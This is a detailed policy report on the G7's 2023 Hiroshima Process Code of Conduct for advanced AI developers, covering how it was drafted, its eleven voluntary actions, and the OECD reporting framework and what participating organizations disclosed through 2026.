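# The G7's Hiroshima Process Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Developers

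## How the G7 wrote the code and what its eleven actions ask

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* ("the code") is a list of eleven voluntary actions for organizations that build the most capable AI systems. The G7 leaders published it on 30 October 2023. The G7 is a forum of seven industrial democracies (Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its work. The G7 cannot make law and has no secretariat. It turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for the groundwork. The OECD is an intergovernmental body with 38 member states and had issued its own AI principles in 2019.

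In 2023 most governments had principles on AI, but few had laws. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes a wave of ethical guidelines in the late 2010s, followed by a first round of bills. EU legislators were still negotiating the binding AI Act that the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Canada had a bill on high-impact systems, and the United States had a voluntary risk management framework from NIST, its standards institute. Foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, were spreading faster than any of these efforts advanced.

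### From the Hiroshima summit to the December framework

On 19 May 2023, at their summit in Hiroshima, the G7 leaders set up the Hiroshima AI Process to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. An explainer on the launch in The Hindu called the task "really challenging" because the members diverged on how to regulate AI risks. The EU wanted binding rules, but an unnamed Japanese official told The Japan Times (2023) in July that Japan's approach would probably be closer to the American attitude than to the EU's, because the government hoped AI would lift economic growth. The newspaper added that a softer Japanese line could weaken the EU's effort to make its own rules a global benchmark.

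A voluntary code suited both camps, for different reasons. Margrethe Vestager, a vice president of the European Commission, wanted one because the AI Act would take two and a half to three years to take effect "in the best of cases". She said this on 31 May after a meeting of EU and US officials in Sweden, according to The Star's *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (2023). The Star's *EU, US to ready voluntary AI code of conduct* (2023) reported that Antony Blinken, the US Secretary of State, spoke at the same meeting of the gap between a new technology's arrival and legislation on it. Both expected a draft within weeks, but the finished code took five months and came from the G7.

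In between, in July, the White House published eight voluntary commitments from seven leading AI companies in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which also announced work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Adobe, joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

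The G7's first draft drew heavily on the eight White House commitments. The G7 digital and technology ministers' statement of 7 September 2023 set out ten possible principles for developers. All eight commitments have a counterpart among the ten, in a different order and in places almost word for word. For instance, the principle on reporting "capabilities, limitations and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" repeats the sixth commitment. The G7 added two principles, on risk management plans and on technical standards. The list did not cover training data, though the ministers said they would continue to consider copyright and data protection. They also had an OECD report from that summer, which named disinformation, intellectual property, privacy and security among the members' main concerns.

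A side-by-side comparison of the texts shows that most of the code's list of actions is American in origin, though its "risk-based approach" and attention to risk management also fit the EU's AI Act. Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, was therefore partly right when he said in October that the Act's key principles "serve as inspiration" for international approaches, as EU Reporter reported.

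Asia News Network's *G7 reaches basic agreement on generative AI development guidelines* (2023) reported that negotiators reached basic agreement on eleven principles on 9 October, at an informal meeting in Kyoto alongside the UN's Internet Governance Forum. The new eleventh principle covered data. The public consultation that followed was hasty. The European Commission's survey closed on 20 October, and US agencies were still collecting comments in the last week of the month. Japan's consultation ran from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*, closing six days after the leaders had published the final text. According to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセスの検討状況と今後の進め方* (2023), the results of this outreach were to go to the next stage of the work, the guidelines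 for everyone else who handles AI.

Respondents wanted different changes. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a US trade group, wanted a narrower text. In its letter of 24 October, SIIA (2023) asked the G7 to cover only models more powerful than those already on the market, to define "risk-based approach" by reference to the NIST framework, and to leave the use of copyrighted training data to the courts. In *Response to EC Consultation on Draft G7 Guiding Principles*, Tim Davies of the campaign group Connected by Data asked for an additional principle of support for "diverse affected communities" in overseeing AI.

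The code is softer in several places than the G7's consultation draft, *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*. The draft's eleventh principle called for "data input controls and audits". Under the draft, developers "should commit to" safeguards on personal data and copyrighted material, and on other data that could give a model harmful capabilities. The draft also supported transparency of training datasets. The code dropped the audits and the reference to harmful capabilities. Under the code, developers "are encouraged" to adopt safeguards, and appropriate measures "could include" transparency. The code also added the condition "where technically feasible" to watermarking. The draft told organizations not to build systems that "enable criminal misuse". The code changed "enable" to "promote", which narrows the restriction because a developer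 is much less likely to promote misuse by accident than to enable it.

SIIA had asked for changes on most of these points. It had argued, for example, that no developer can rule out every improper use of a tool. It is unclear whether its letter influenced any negotiator. SIIA did not get the narrower scope it wanted, though the final text does say "the most advanced" systems where the draft had said "advanced". The final text also omits Davies's principle on affected communities.

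On 30 October the leaders welcomed the code and the Guiding Principles, the shorter text on which its actions are based. In the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they called on developers to commit to the code and told their ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. The ministers did so on 1 December. Their statement combines the OECD report, the Guiding Principles, the code and a set of joint projects into one Comprehensive Policy Framework. It also extends the eleven principles to all "AI actors", who include those who develop, deploy and use AI systems, and adds a twelfth principle on digital literacy and responsible use. The code still had eleven actions, addressed to developers.

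### The eleven actions

A company, university, public body or civil society group may endorse the code. Its actions apply from design to use, "when and as applicable".

**Testing and monitoring (actions 1 and 2).** Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce the risks of their systems before and after release. Action 1 calls for internal and independent external testing by a mix of methods, such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points in a system's life, particularly before it goes on the market. Developers should also document their measures and keep datasets and decisions traceable. The code then lists risks that deserve attention, most of which were already on the White House list.

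| Risk under action 1 | White House commitments, July 2023 | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower barriers to developing or acquiring weapons | Nuclear risks; a mention of non-state actors |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a note that this can also serve defence | Nothing of substance |
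| Tool use | Effects of tool use, including control of physical systems | Interference with critical infrastructure |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Models that train other models |
| Societal harm | Bias and discrimination | Breaches of the law, including on privacy |
| Democracy and human rights | No entry | Disinformation and harm to privacy |
| Chain reactions | No entry | An event whose effects spread through a whole city, field of activity or community |

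The G7's list of risks is longer than the one in the White House commitments, but its promise to address them is weaker. Companies that signed the White House commitments said they would give the risks on their list "significant attention" in testing every major new model within scope. Under the code, organizations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate". The White House commitments on particular models covered only models more powerful than any then released, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as the named benchmarks, while the code has no such limit.

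Action 2 covers monitoring for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release, keeping records of what people report, and fixing the problems found. This is broader than the matching White House commitment, which covered only the discovery and reporting of flaws by outsiders, but the White House text was firmer on that point. Companies committed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to add AI to their existing bounty schemes. The code uses the same phrase, "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", but only as an example of what developers "are encouraged to consider".

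**Disclosure and information sharing (actions 3 and 4).** Under action 3, developers should publish a transparency report with every significant new release. The report should cover safety and human rights evaluations, the system's capabilities and limits, its effects on society, and red-teaming results. It should be clear enough for deployers (organizations that put a system to use) and ordinary users to understand. Under action 4, developers should share information with one another, governments and researchers, including evaluation reports and details of dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Action 4 also mentions incident reporting but does not define an incident or name an authority to receive the report. Its last line, which was not in the October draft, protects intellectual property.

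**Governance and security (actions 5 and 6).** Under action 5, an organization should write, publish and regularly update its risk management policies, and train its staff in them. It should also disclose its privacy policies, including those for user prompts and system outputs. The G7 had no White House commitment to copy when it wrote this action.

For action 6, the G7 closely copied a White House text. Both texts call for a "robust insider threat detection program", for guarding model weights as carefully as a firm's most valuable trade secrets, and for working with them in a secure environment. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, so stealing them is, for most purposes, stealing the model. The G7 asked for more security than the White House had. The White House text dealt with unreleased weights, while the code also covers algorithms, servers and datasets, and adds physical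 security, an assessment of cyber risks, a process for managing vulnerabilities and regular reviews.

**Provenance and standards (actions 7 and 10).** Under action 7, developers should build ways for people to recognize AI-generated content, such as watermarks or other provenance data (information attached to a file that shows where it came from). The data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The White House commitment covered only sound and images. The code refers to content in general, which includes text, although SIIA had warned that existing tools could not reliably identify AI-written text. Action 10 encourages developers to help write international technical standards, including on watermarking, and to use them where appropriate.

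**Research and social benefit (actions 8 and 9).** Action 8 covers research on safety, security and trust, and investment in tools that reduce risks, including those to the environment and climate. Under action 9, developers should prioritize systems that help with the climate crisis, global health and education. They should also support digital literacy and work with community groups to choose which problems to tackle. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a company had failed to do this.

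**Data (action 11).** Only part of the October draft of this action survived. It encourages developers to limit harmful bias by managing the quality of training data, to keep systems from revealing confidential information, and to respect privacy and copyright.

### How strongly the text binds

The code is not legally binding, and its opening paragraph describes it as "voluntary guidance". It rarely states exactly what developers who adopt it are committing to, though a voluntary code could do so.

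The code uses verbs of several strengths without explaining the difference. The most common is "should." Organizations "commit" to something only in actions 1 and 8. They "are expected" to publish governance policies under action 5. They "are encouraged" to do everything in action 10 and nearly everything in action 11, where the only "should" applies to obeying the law, which is already mandatory. "Commit" is the oddest of these words, because a commitment needs someone to make it. The code was published without any named companies behind it, whereas the White House list had them from the first day. The European Commission promised that the "first signatories" would follow soon, but *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies have not signed on to the code in the way they did to some national commitments.

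Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur more than a dozen times in the eleven actions. Developers should use AI systems as intended "as and when appropriate commensurate to the level of risk", wording that makes the instruction difficult to violate. Action 2 only encourages developers to consider bug bounties, so a company that considers one and decides against it has followed that part of the action.

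The code also sets no numerical standards. It does not define an "advanced" system by computing power or capability, so each organization judges for itself whether the code covers its products. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suppose that the G7 left the term open to keep up with the technology. The code sets no deadline for publishing a transparency report or fixing a flaw. The preamble rules out systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, security and human rights, but the code does not specify a test result that should stop a release.

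Some requests are still firm. The code uses a plain "should" for both the transparency report on each significant release and the measures for storing model weights securely. An outsider could check at least the report.

Governments have as much discretion as companies. Under the preamble, different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions. The ministers had explained in September that these could be laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments, or a mixture.

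There is a reasonable case for the code's looseness. The G7 presented it as something to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and a stopgap is only useful if it arrives early. It also had to be acceptable to the EU, which was about to legislate, and to Japan and the United States, which preferred lighter regulation. The Commission told survey respondents that the principles would have no effect on the AI Act negotiations, according to the form completed by the consultancy EY (2023). Firmer language might have made that assurance harder to give. In September, the University of Tokyo Institute for Future Initiatives' *AI の責任ある展開に向けて* (2023) had recommended a similar approach, urging the G7 to respect the different rules of countries and sectors and to work on making them compatible.

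Habuka and Socol de la Osa add that soft law can have effects without enforcement. Firms may follow it in anticipation of regulation, contracts may refer to it, courts may weigh it when they decide on liability, and legislators may borrow from it. Each of these effects depends on someone choosing to use it. They also concede that there is no guarantee anyone will follow soft law, and they propose improvements to the code, including a common vocabulary and a means of redress for people harmed by AI.

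The law firm Jones Day criticized the October draft as "aspirational and lacking in detail" in *Draft Principles On Advanced Artificial Intelligence Signal Increased Efforts Toward Global Cooperation* (2023). The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that welcomes the Hiroshima process, told the G7 in a June 2025 statement, reproduced in its *Hiroshima AI Process*, that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". Cupać (2025) notes in *The Gender Code* that neither the code nor the Guiding Principles mentions gender, although general language on discrimination may cover it.

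The defence works better for the question of whether AI rules should be law than for the code's undefined terms. Seven countries and the EU could hardly have settled that question in five months, and they were sensible not to try. But SIIA, which generally opposes heavy regulation, complained that the draft did not define "lifecycle" or "traceability". It noted that the OECD had already defined the first and that the EU and the United States had agreed on a definition of the second. The final code still uses both words without defining them. Defining a "significant" release, or setting a deadline for reporting on it, would not obviously have conflicted with any member's law either.

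### The promised review

The code describes itself as a "living document", and the leaders undertook to review and update it as necessary, but the G7 has not changed the wording of the eleven actions. In August 2026 the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (2023) still linked to the original texts, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) still carried the version of 30 October 2023. CAIDP's list of official G7 documents, whose latest entries date from December 2025, contains no revised code. Outside the code, the G7 added the twelfth principle, for AI actors in general, and the OECD opened a questionnaire in February 2025 on how organizations apply the code. The OECD has since revised the questionnaire.

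One reason may be that the G7's interest shifted. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* found governance of the leading models "mostly absent" from the discussions at a later summit, and described a wider turn toward innovation, sovereignty and competition. The technology has also changed. The code never mentions AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over several steps with limited human direction. Its closest reference is the phrase "system interaction and tool use" in the risk list, which the G7 took from the White House commitments of July 2023.

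## Who supports the code and how the OECD reporting works

No company has formally signed the code, because the G7 created no way to sign it. The preamble refers to organizations that "may endorse" the code but does not explain how. The G7 leaders asked developers to commit to it but provided no form or contact office for doing so. Neither the G7 nor the OECD publishes a list of signatories. The closest equivalent is *Supporters*, a web page run by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications for governments and organizations that back "the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process", which they can do without promising to apply the code.

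### Four kinds of support

The G7 governments adopted the code by publishing it, and they have reaffirmed it since. In December 2025, for example, their ministers noted interest in the "continued uptake" of the OECD's reporting framework, according to CAIDP. The code's actions are meant for developers, so a government that adopts it commits to little more than promoting it.

A larger set of governments belongs to the Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. Newsday reported that Fumio Kishida, then prime minister, announced it at the OECD in Paris and said 49 countries and regions had joined, without naming any. The group had 57 countries and one region by late October 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). Slides from the ministry show that the Philippines,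 Senegal and Peru joined over the winter. The newest official figure is 66 countries and regions, from the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026).

Members of the Friends Group do not have to apply the code. The action plan the group adopted in Tokyo in March (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026) is entirely voluntary and consists largely of workshops, training and shared web pages. Only 34 of the 66 members attended that meeting, and only four governments (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) lead projects under the plan. Singapore and Japan are to lead the project most closely related to the code, which compares it with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states.

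Companies and other bodies can join the Partners' Community, which Japan added in February 2025 with 16 founding members. The community had 38 members by March 2026. Some partners, such as the World Bank and CAIDP, do not develop advanced AI, so most of the code does not apply to them.

A company can also just announce its support. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* reproduced the headings of all eleven actions in 2023 and added "we support them all", which is about as clear an endorsement as the code has received. The statement had no further consequences because no institution was there to receive it or to ask the company later what it had done. Inflection AI does not appear in the register of reports that the OECD has since opened.

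Filing a report with the OECD is the only kind of support for the code that comes with rules. Under the rules on the reporting website, the OECD lists organizations under a label called the HAIP Brand (short for Hiroshima AI Process) if they "commit to" the code and complete the OECD's questionnaire. The questionnaire has no box for making that commitment, so in practice filing the report seems to count as making it.

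### From Trento to the launch

The G7 promised in the code's preamble to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms". Ministers returned to this promise in Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. In an annex to their declaration, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, they wrote that the tools were meant to foster accountability and to "understand the impact and effectiveness" of the code. The G7's working group on digital policy then turned to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire with help from experts in business, universities and civil society.

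A company can use a questionnaire to describe how it tests its models, but its answers will not show whether it would have tested them the same way without the code.

The OECD (2024) announced a trial of the draft in July. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the starting date as 9 July, while the G7 ministers' October statement gives 19 July. Both give 6 September as the end date. Twenty organizations from ten countries took part, including large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes and firms that sell AI auditing. They came from Canada, Germany, Japan, Britain, the United States and five countries outside the G7 (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland). No organizations from France or Italy took part, although Italy was chairing the G7 at the time.

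After the pilot, the OECD set out to compare the draft with other reporting schemes, shorten it where they overlapped, and build an online form. The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) announced the finished version on 23 December.

When the framework opened on 7 February 2025, the OECD (2025) named thirteen companies that had pledged to complete the questionnaire. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). The OECD asked for the first reports by 15 April and welcomed later ones at any time.

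### Filing a report

To be eligible, an organization must first be in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Membership of the Friends Group does not make a country eligible.

The organization then completes an online form. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* estimates that this takes about three to four hours if the information is at hand and colleagues cooperate. The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions in seven sections, and most called for free-text answers. That count slightly understates the form's length, because one question on information security has five parts. Version 2.0 keeps the seven sections but has 31 numbered questions.

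| Section | Actions of the code | Questions in first version | Questions in version 2.0 | Example of a topic in the first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 | Tests that decide whether a system is ready to leave development |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 | Limits on access to model weights |
| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 | Published evaluation and red-teaming results |
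| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 | Public reporting of incidents |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 | Labels and watermarks |
| Safety research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 | Research on social and environmental risks |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 | Support for digital literacy |

The organization has to answer every question and leave out confidential material. It also attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge at the time.

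Before publishing a report, OECD staff check that the organization is in an eligible country, has answered every question, and has provided working links. They do not check whether the answers are true. A developer could therefore pass these checks while describing a red-teaming programme that does not exist. It could also pass while admitting that it does no red-teaming, since "no" is a complete answer. The OECD may request supporting information that it will not publish, but it is unclear how it would use this information if it does not assess the substance of reports.

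The OECD says on its register of reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" what organizations submit. It adds that the HAIP Brand is not an endorsement of an organization's practices or a certification that the organization complies with the code. The OECD publishes each report in full under the organization's name, in effect leaving readers to check the claims.

### Renewal and delisting

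The rules require organizations to complete the questionnaire at least every twelve months, but the OECD's announcements use softer wording. In 2025, the OECD said reporting organizations were "welcome" to update their reports annually, and in 2026 it "invited" them to do so.

An organization may lose its place on the HAIP Brand page for any of four reasons:

- It turns out not to be in an eligible country.
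- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It does not respond in time when the OECD asks for an additional submission.
- It has acted out of line with its report, or has knowingly given inaccurate information.

The last ground is the only one that concerns an organization's conduct. It is hard to see how the OECD would come to apply it, because its staff do not investigate the reports and the published rules include no complaints procedure. A journalist or a former employee might expose a false report, but the rules do not specify who would then decide the matter.

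There is no sign that the OECD has delisted any organization. On 30 November 2026 its register still included all 25 reports from the first version. Nine of them, including those from AI21 Labs, SoftBank and Amazon, were more than a year old and had not been followed by a newer report from the same organization. Under the rules, the OECD "may" delist in such cases but does not have to. It had some reason to be lenient in 2026, because many of the first reports were due for renewal in April, when it was about to replace the questionnaire.

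### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD announced a pilot of the new version at the Friends Group meeting in March 2026. Organizations from seven countries tested it, and the OECD (2026) launched it in Paris on 28 May, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. The main aim was to attract more participants, particularly small and medium-sized firms.

Respondents to the OECD's new form, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, first state whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products on top of models), deployers, or some combination of these. Labels show which questions the OECD recommends for each role. The question about sources of training data, for instance, is labeled only for model developers. The framework now reaches well beyond the advanced AI developers the code addresses, and RATP, the Paris public transport operator, has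 filed a report.

Most questions now have boxes to tick, usually followed by space for an explanation. An organization can tick independent red-teaming, for example, and then state whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. Tick boxes are quicker to complete and easier to compare than essays, but they also give respondents wording they might not have chosen themselves. Two of the copyright "safeguards" listed describe AI training as a "non-consumptive" use of data and data preparation as "transformative", which sound more like a developer's defence in a copyright case than protections for authors.

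Several parts of the OECD reporting form cover AI agents, which the code never mentions. Organizations say whether they build or use agents and which controls they apply, such as restrictions on an agent's tools, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what the agent did. They can also answer "Not currently implemented." Other boxes cover risks from agents interacting with one another, the ability to interrupt an agent mid-task, and whether users learn that a system is acting on their behalf.

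Version 2.0 also changes the questions about severe risks. In the first version, the OECD already asked how organizations work with others on "systemic risks". The new wording is risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts", which is clearer but not obviously wider. A more important change is a new question on thresholds, in which organizations explain at what point they would consider a severe risk "unreasonable" unless they reduced it. An OECD note cites the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in 2024, as one model for such thresholds. Neither Version 2.0 nor the code sets a threshold, but a developer now has to disclose the one it uses or describe how it makes such decisions without one.

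Small firms benefit mostly from the new format. They can often tick "not applicable", or indicate that a contract makes their model or infrastructure supplier responsible for a security measure. They can also pick tools from an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch. However, the form takes more reading than the old one because it has follow-up questions and long lists of options. The OECD has added an optional question on the staff time and annual cost of compliance, and the answers may show whether small firms find the burden lighter.

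### The pledges of 2025 and 2026

More than 50 organizations had pledged to use version 2.0 by its launch, or 57 according to a guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. As in 2025, they promised only to fill in the questionnaire, which is a smaller commitment than following the code. The first thirteen were all sizeable companies from Japan or the United States. The 2026 list is much more varied and includes many French firms, from the model developer Mistral AI to small start-ups, as well as Cohere of Canada and the retailer Zalando.

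All thirteen companies from 2025 kept their pledge. The OECD had published seven of their reports by the April deadline and five more by 23 April. It published Amazon's on 31 October.

Anthropic and NTT are not on the 2026 list, but they have not withdrawn. Both have filed version 2.0 reports, as has Hitachi, another first-round participant that is not on the list. The reverse is more common. More than half of the organizations on the list, including Amazon, Mistral AI, Preferred Networks and SoftBank, pledged in May 2026 but had no version 2.0 report on the register at the end of November.

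It is too early to call these pledges broken. The OECD set no final deadline, only a cut-off of 1 September for reports to count in its next analysis. It also appears to publish reports in batches, since none appeared on the register between 29 December 2025 and 2 October 2026, when 31 appeared on the same day, so some of the missing organizations may already have filed. Meta, by contrast, made no pledge in either year and has no report on the register.

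## What organizations say in their reports

At the end of November 2026, the OECD's register held 60 reports from 44 organizations. The organizations wrote the reports themselves for publication, and nobody at the OECD checks whether they are true, which limits their value as evidence. They are still worth reading because a company takes some risk if it publishes a false description of its testing under its own name, and because the answers show which practices companies think are worth claiming. Omissions are harder to interpret, since an organization that does not mention a practice may not have it, may consider it confidential, or may have filled in the form in a hurry.

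### Who filed in 2025

Counts of first-round reports range from 19 to 25 because organizations kept filing all year. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* listed the first 19 in April 2025. TELUS Digital, a subsidiary of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, became the twentieth on 28 May. The OECD's September 2025 paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers those 20. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had brought the total to 24 by 18 November, and the Indian company Infosys became the 25th and last on 29 December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes the September paper as an analysis of all 25 reports, but five of them came out after it.

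| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports from June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **25** | **31** |

Most of the first organizations to file reports were large. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues for the Brookings Institution, classifies every report except Infosys's by the organization's size, using OECD categories. Eighteen of the 24 came from large organizations, three from medium-sized ones and three from micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten employees.

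The same 24 reports total 500 pages, but their lengths vary widely. Microsoft filed 60 pages, while Data Privacy and AI, a German micro-enterprise, filed nine. All nine Japanese reports have between 10 and 18 pages. Most of the large American companies wrote at least 23, but Anthropic wrote only ten. A report's length is a poor guide to the organization's size or importance. For example, MGOIT, a Romanian micro-enterprise, wrote more than any Japanese company.

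The first form had no question about an organization's role in the AI industry, so readers have to infer it from what each one does. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop leading general-purpose models. AI21 Labs and Preferred Networks build their own models on a smaller scale. KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and TELUS are telecoms companies. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also submitted a report, although it is not the kind of developer the G7 had in mind when it wrote the code.

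### Who filed in 2026

Organizations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Sixteen came from organizations that had also filed in 2025. The other fifteen came from new participants, including all nine French organizations. France held the G7 presidency that year, which probably helped recruit them. No organization from Britain or Italy, both G7 members, has filed in either round.

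Many of the newcomers apply AI in a particular business and are not known for developing models. Jus Mundi offers legal research, Malt runs a marketplace for freelancers, and Criteo sells advertising technology. The OECD wanted this wider participation, but it means figures for "reporting organizations" in 2025 and 2026 describe different populations.

Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere filed in the second round. Google almost certainly did too, since one American entry on the register lacks a name, as Google's entry did in 2025. Amazon, Mistral AI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are missing from the second round, and xAI did not file in the first round either. No Chinese developer has filed in either round, and China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Global Partnership on AI.

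Four more reports appeared in November, from organizations in France, Japan, South Korea and the United States. None of these organizations is a leading model developer. The OECD will use reports that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis, so Amazon and Mistral AI still have time to take part.

### The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports

The OECD published its findings in September 2025 rather than in June as planned. *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its summary, lists ten findings but gives almost no numbers apart from the count of 20 reports. It describes practices as common among "many" or "most" organizations, or present at "a small number" of them, so a reader cannot tell how many organizations follow each practice. A June 2026 guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which draws on the OECD paper and the first-round reports, adds detail on individual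 questions but uses similar language.

Organizations evaluated risk in widely varying ways. Some assessed risks to society, and others looked only at particular applications. Many used red-teaming, sometimes with AI tools assisting human testers. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safeguards apply. According to the ministry, many organizations combined measurements, such as bias scores and false-positive rates, with expert judgement. The OECD (2025) said in a press release that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, particularly for systemic and society-wide risks.

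Outside testing was common but not universal. The ministry found that many organizations valued external experts, and some commissioned tests from them or compared outside results with their own. Others used no outside body, although action 1 of the code calls for independent external testing. Nobody has published a count of these organizations, so their share of the group is unknown.

The OECD asked organizations how they worked with others "across sectors" on systemic risks, and they interpreted the question differently. Some described joint work in industry and government forums. Others, according to the ministry, described cooperation between their own departments. Participants later told the OECD that they wanted a shared glossary.

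To keep their systems secure, organizations reported testing them in secure environments, releasing them in stages, filtering training data and moderating outputs. Many used penetration tests, in which specialists simulate an attack, and "zero-trust" architecture, in which no user or device is trusted by default. A few were exploring the security problems that artificial general intelligence might bring. Organizations' copyright measures included filtering out pirated material, removing duplicates so that a model is less likely to memorize a text, and respecting website owners' requests not to use their content for training.

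These precautions are sensible, but most are ordinary corporate security. The code's more specific request is to protect model weights, and a company can describe its encryption and access controls truthfully and at length without showing that they would stop a determined thief.

Companies that serve the public tended to publish model or system cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed such information in contracts. The cards describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Disclosure in a contract may serve the buyer well, but it does little for anyone else, and action 3 of the code is about public reporting. Organizations commonly worked with universities and governments, and less often with civil society.

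On governance, the OECD found dedicated AI teams, specialist committees, board oversight and incident response plans. It also reported "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures" and growing investment in safety research. The research covered subjects such as cybersecurity, bias and fairness, and organizations often carried it out through internal projects, open-source work or partnerships. The reports probably cannot support the claims about growth. They came from a single round, with no earlier one for comparison, and an organization's own statement that it is investing more is weak evidence unless it gives figures for at least two years.

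Provenance was the weakest area technically. Most organizations told users they were dealing with AI, through their policies or the design of their products. Far fewer had tools that mark the content itself, such as watermarks, cryptographic signatures or content credentials (a tamper-evident record attached to a file). Some larger firms were piloting these tools, but adoption beyond them was limited. Action 7 is largely about recognizing content after it has left the system, and a notice on a chatbot's website does not stay with an image that someone copies from it.

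The OECD also found that organizations described projects in healthcare, education, accessibility and climate action, often linking them to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Several said that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities among their technical, legal and executive staff. Some saw reporting as a diplomatic signal, while others saw it as a way to prepare for regulation or reassure clients.

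Participants also objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would penalize honesty and discourage others from joining. The concern about honesty has some merit, since a firm that admits a weakness should not rank below one that hides it. But the objection also suits firms whose answers would compare badly, and without some comparison, firms gain little more from a careful report than from a perfunctory one.

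### What organizations reported about AI agents

The OECD has started to publish findings from the second round, and the new tick boxes make it easier to include counts.

Twenty-six of the 31 organizations build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December 2026. Some have a few internal research agents, while others include agent features in thousands of product releases. Uses include customer service, legal research, healthcare and online marketplaces.

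| Practice among the 26 organizations with agents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 | 77% |
| Describe how their lifecycle risk management deals with agents | 16 | 62% |
| Assess the whole system, not only the model | 8 | 31% |

A model with access to a company's email and payment system poses quite different risks from the same model when it can only write text, and testing the model alone will miss the difference. The eight organizations therefore also consider an agent's tools, the data and memory it can reach, the systems it connects to, and the work it supports. Their methods include threat modelling, in which staff work out in advance how an attack or failure could happen, and reviews of the system's architecture.

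The other 18 organizations may do these things without describing them. But the OECD asked them directly about agents, so an omission is stronger evidence of a gap in practice than it would have been in 2025. Six organizations that build or use agents reported no specific practice for identifying the risks. The shares apply only to organizations that chose to report, and companies that have given agents little thought had less reason to do so.

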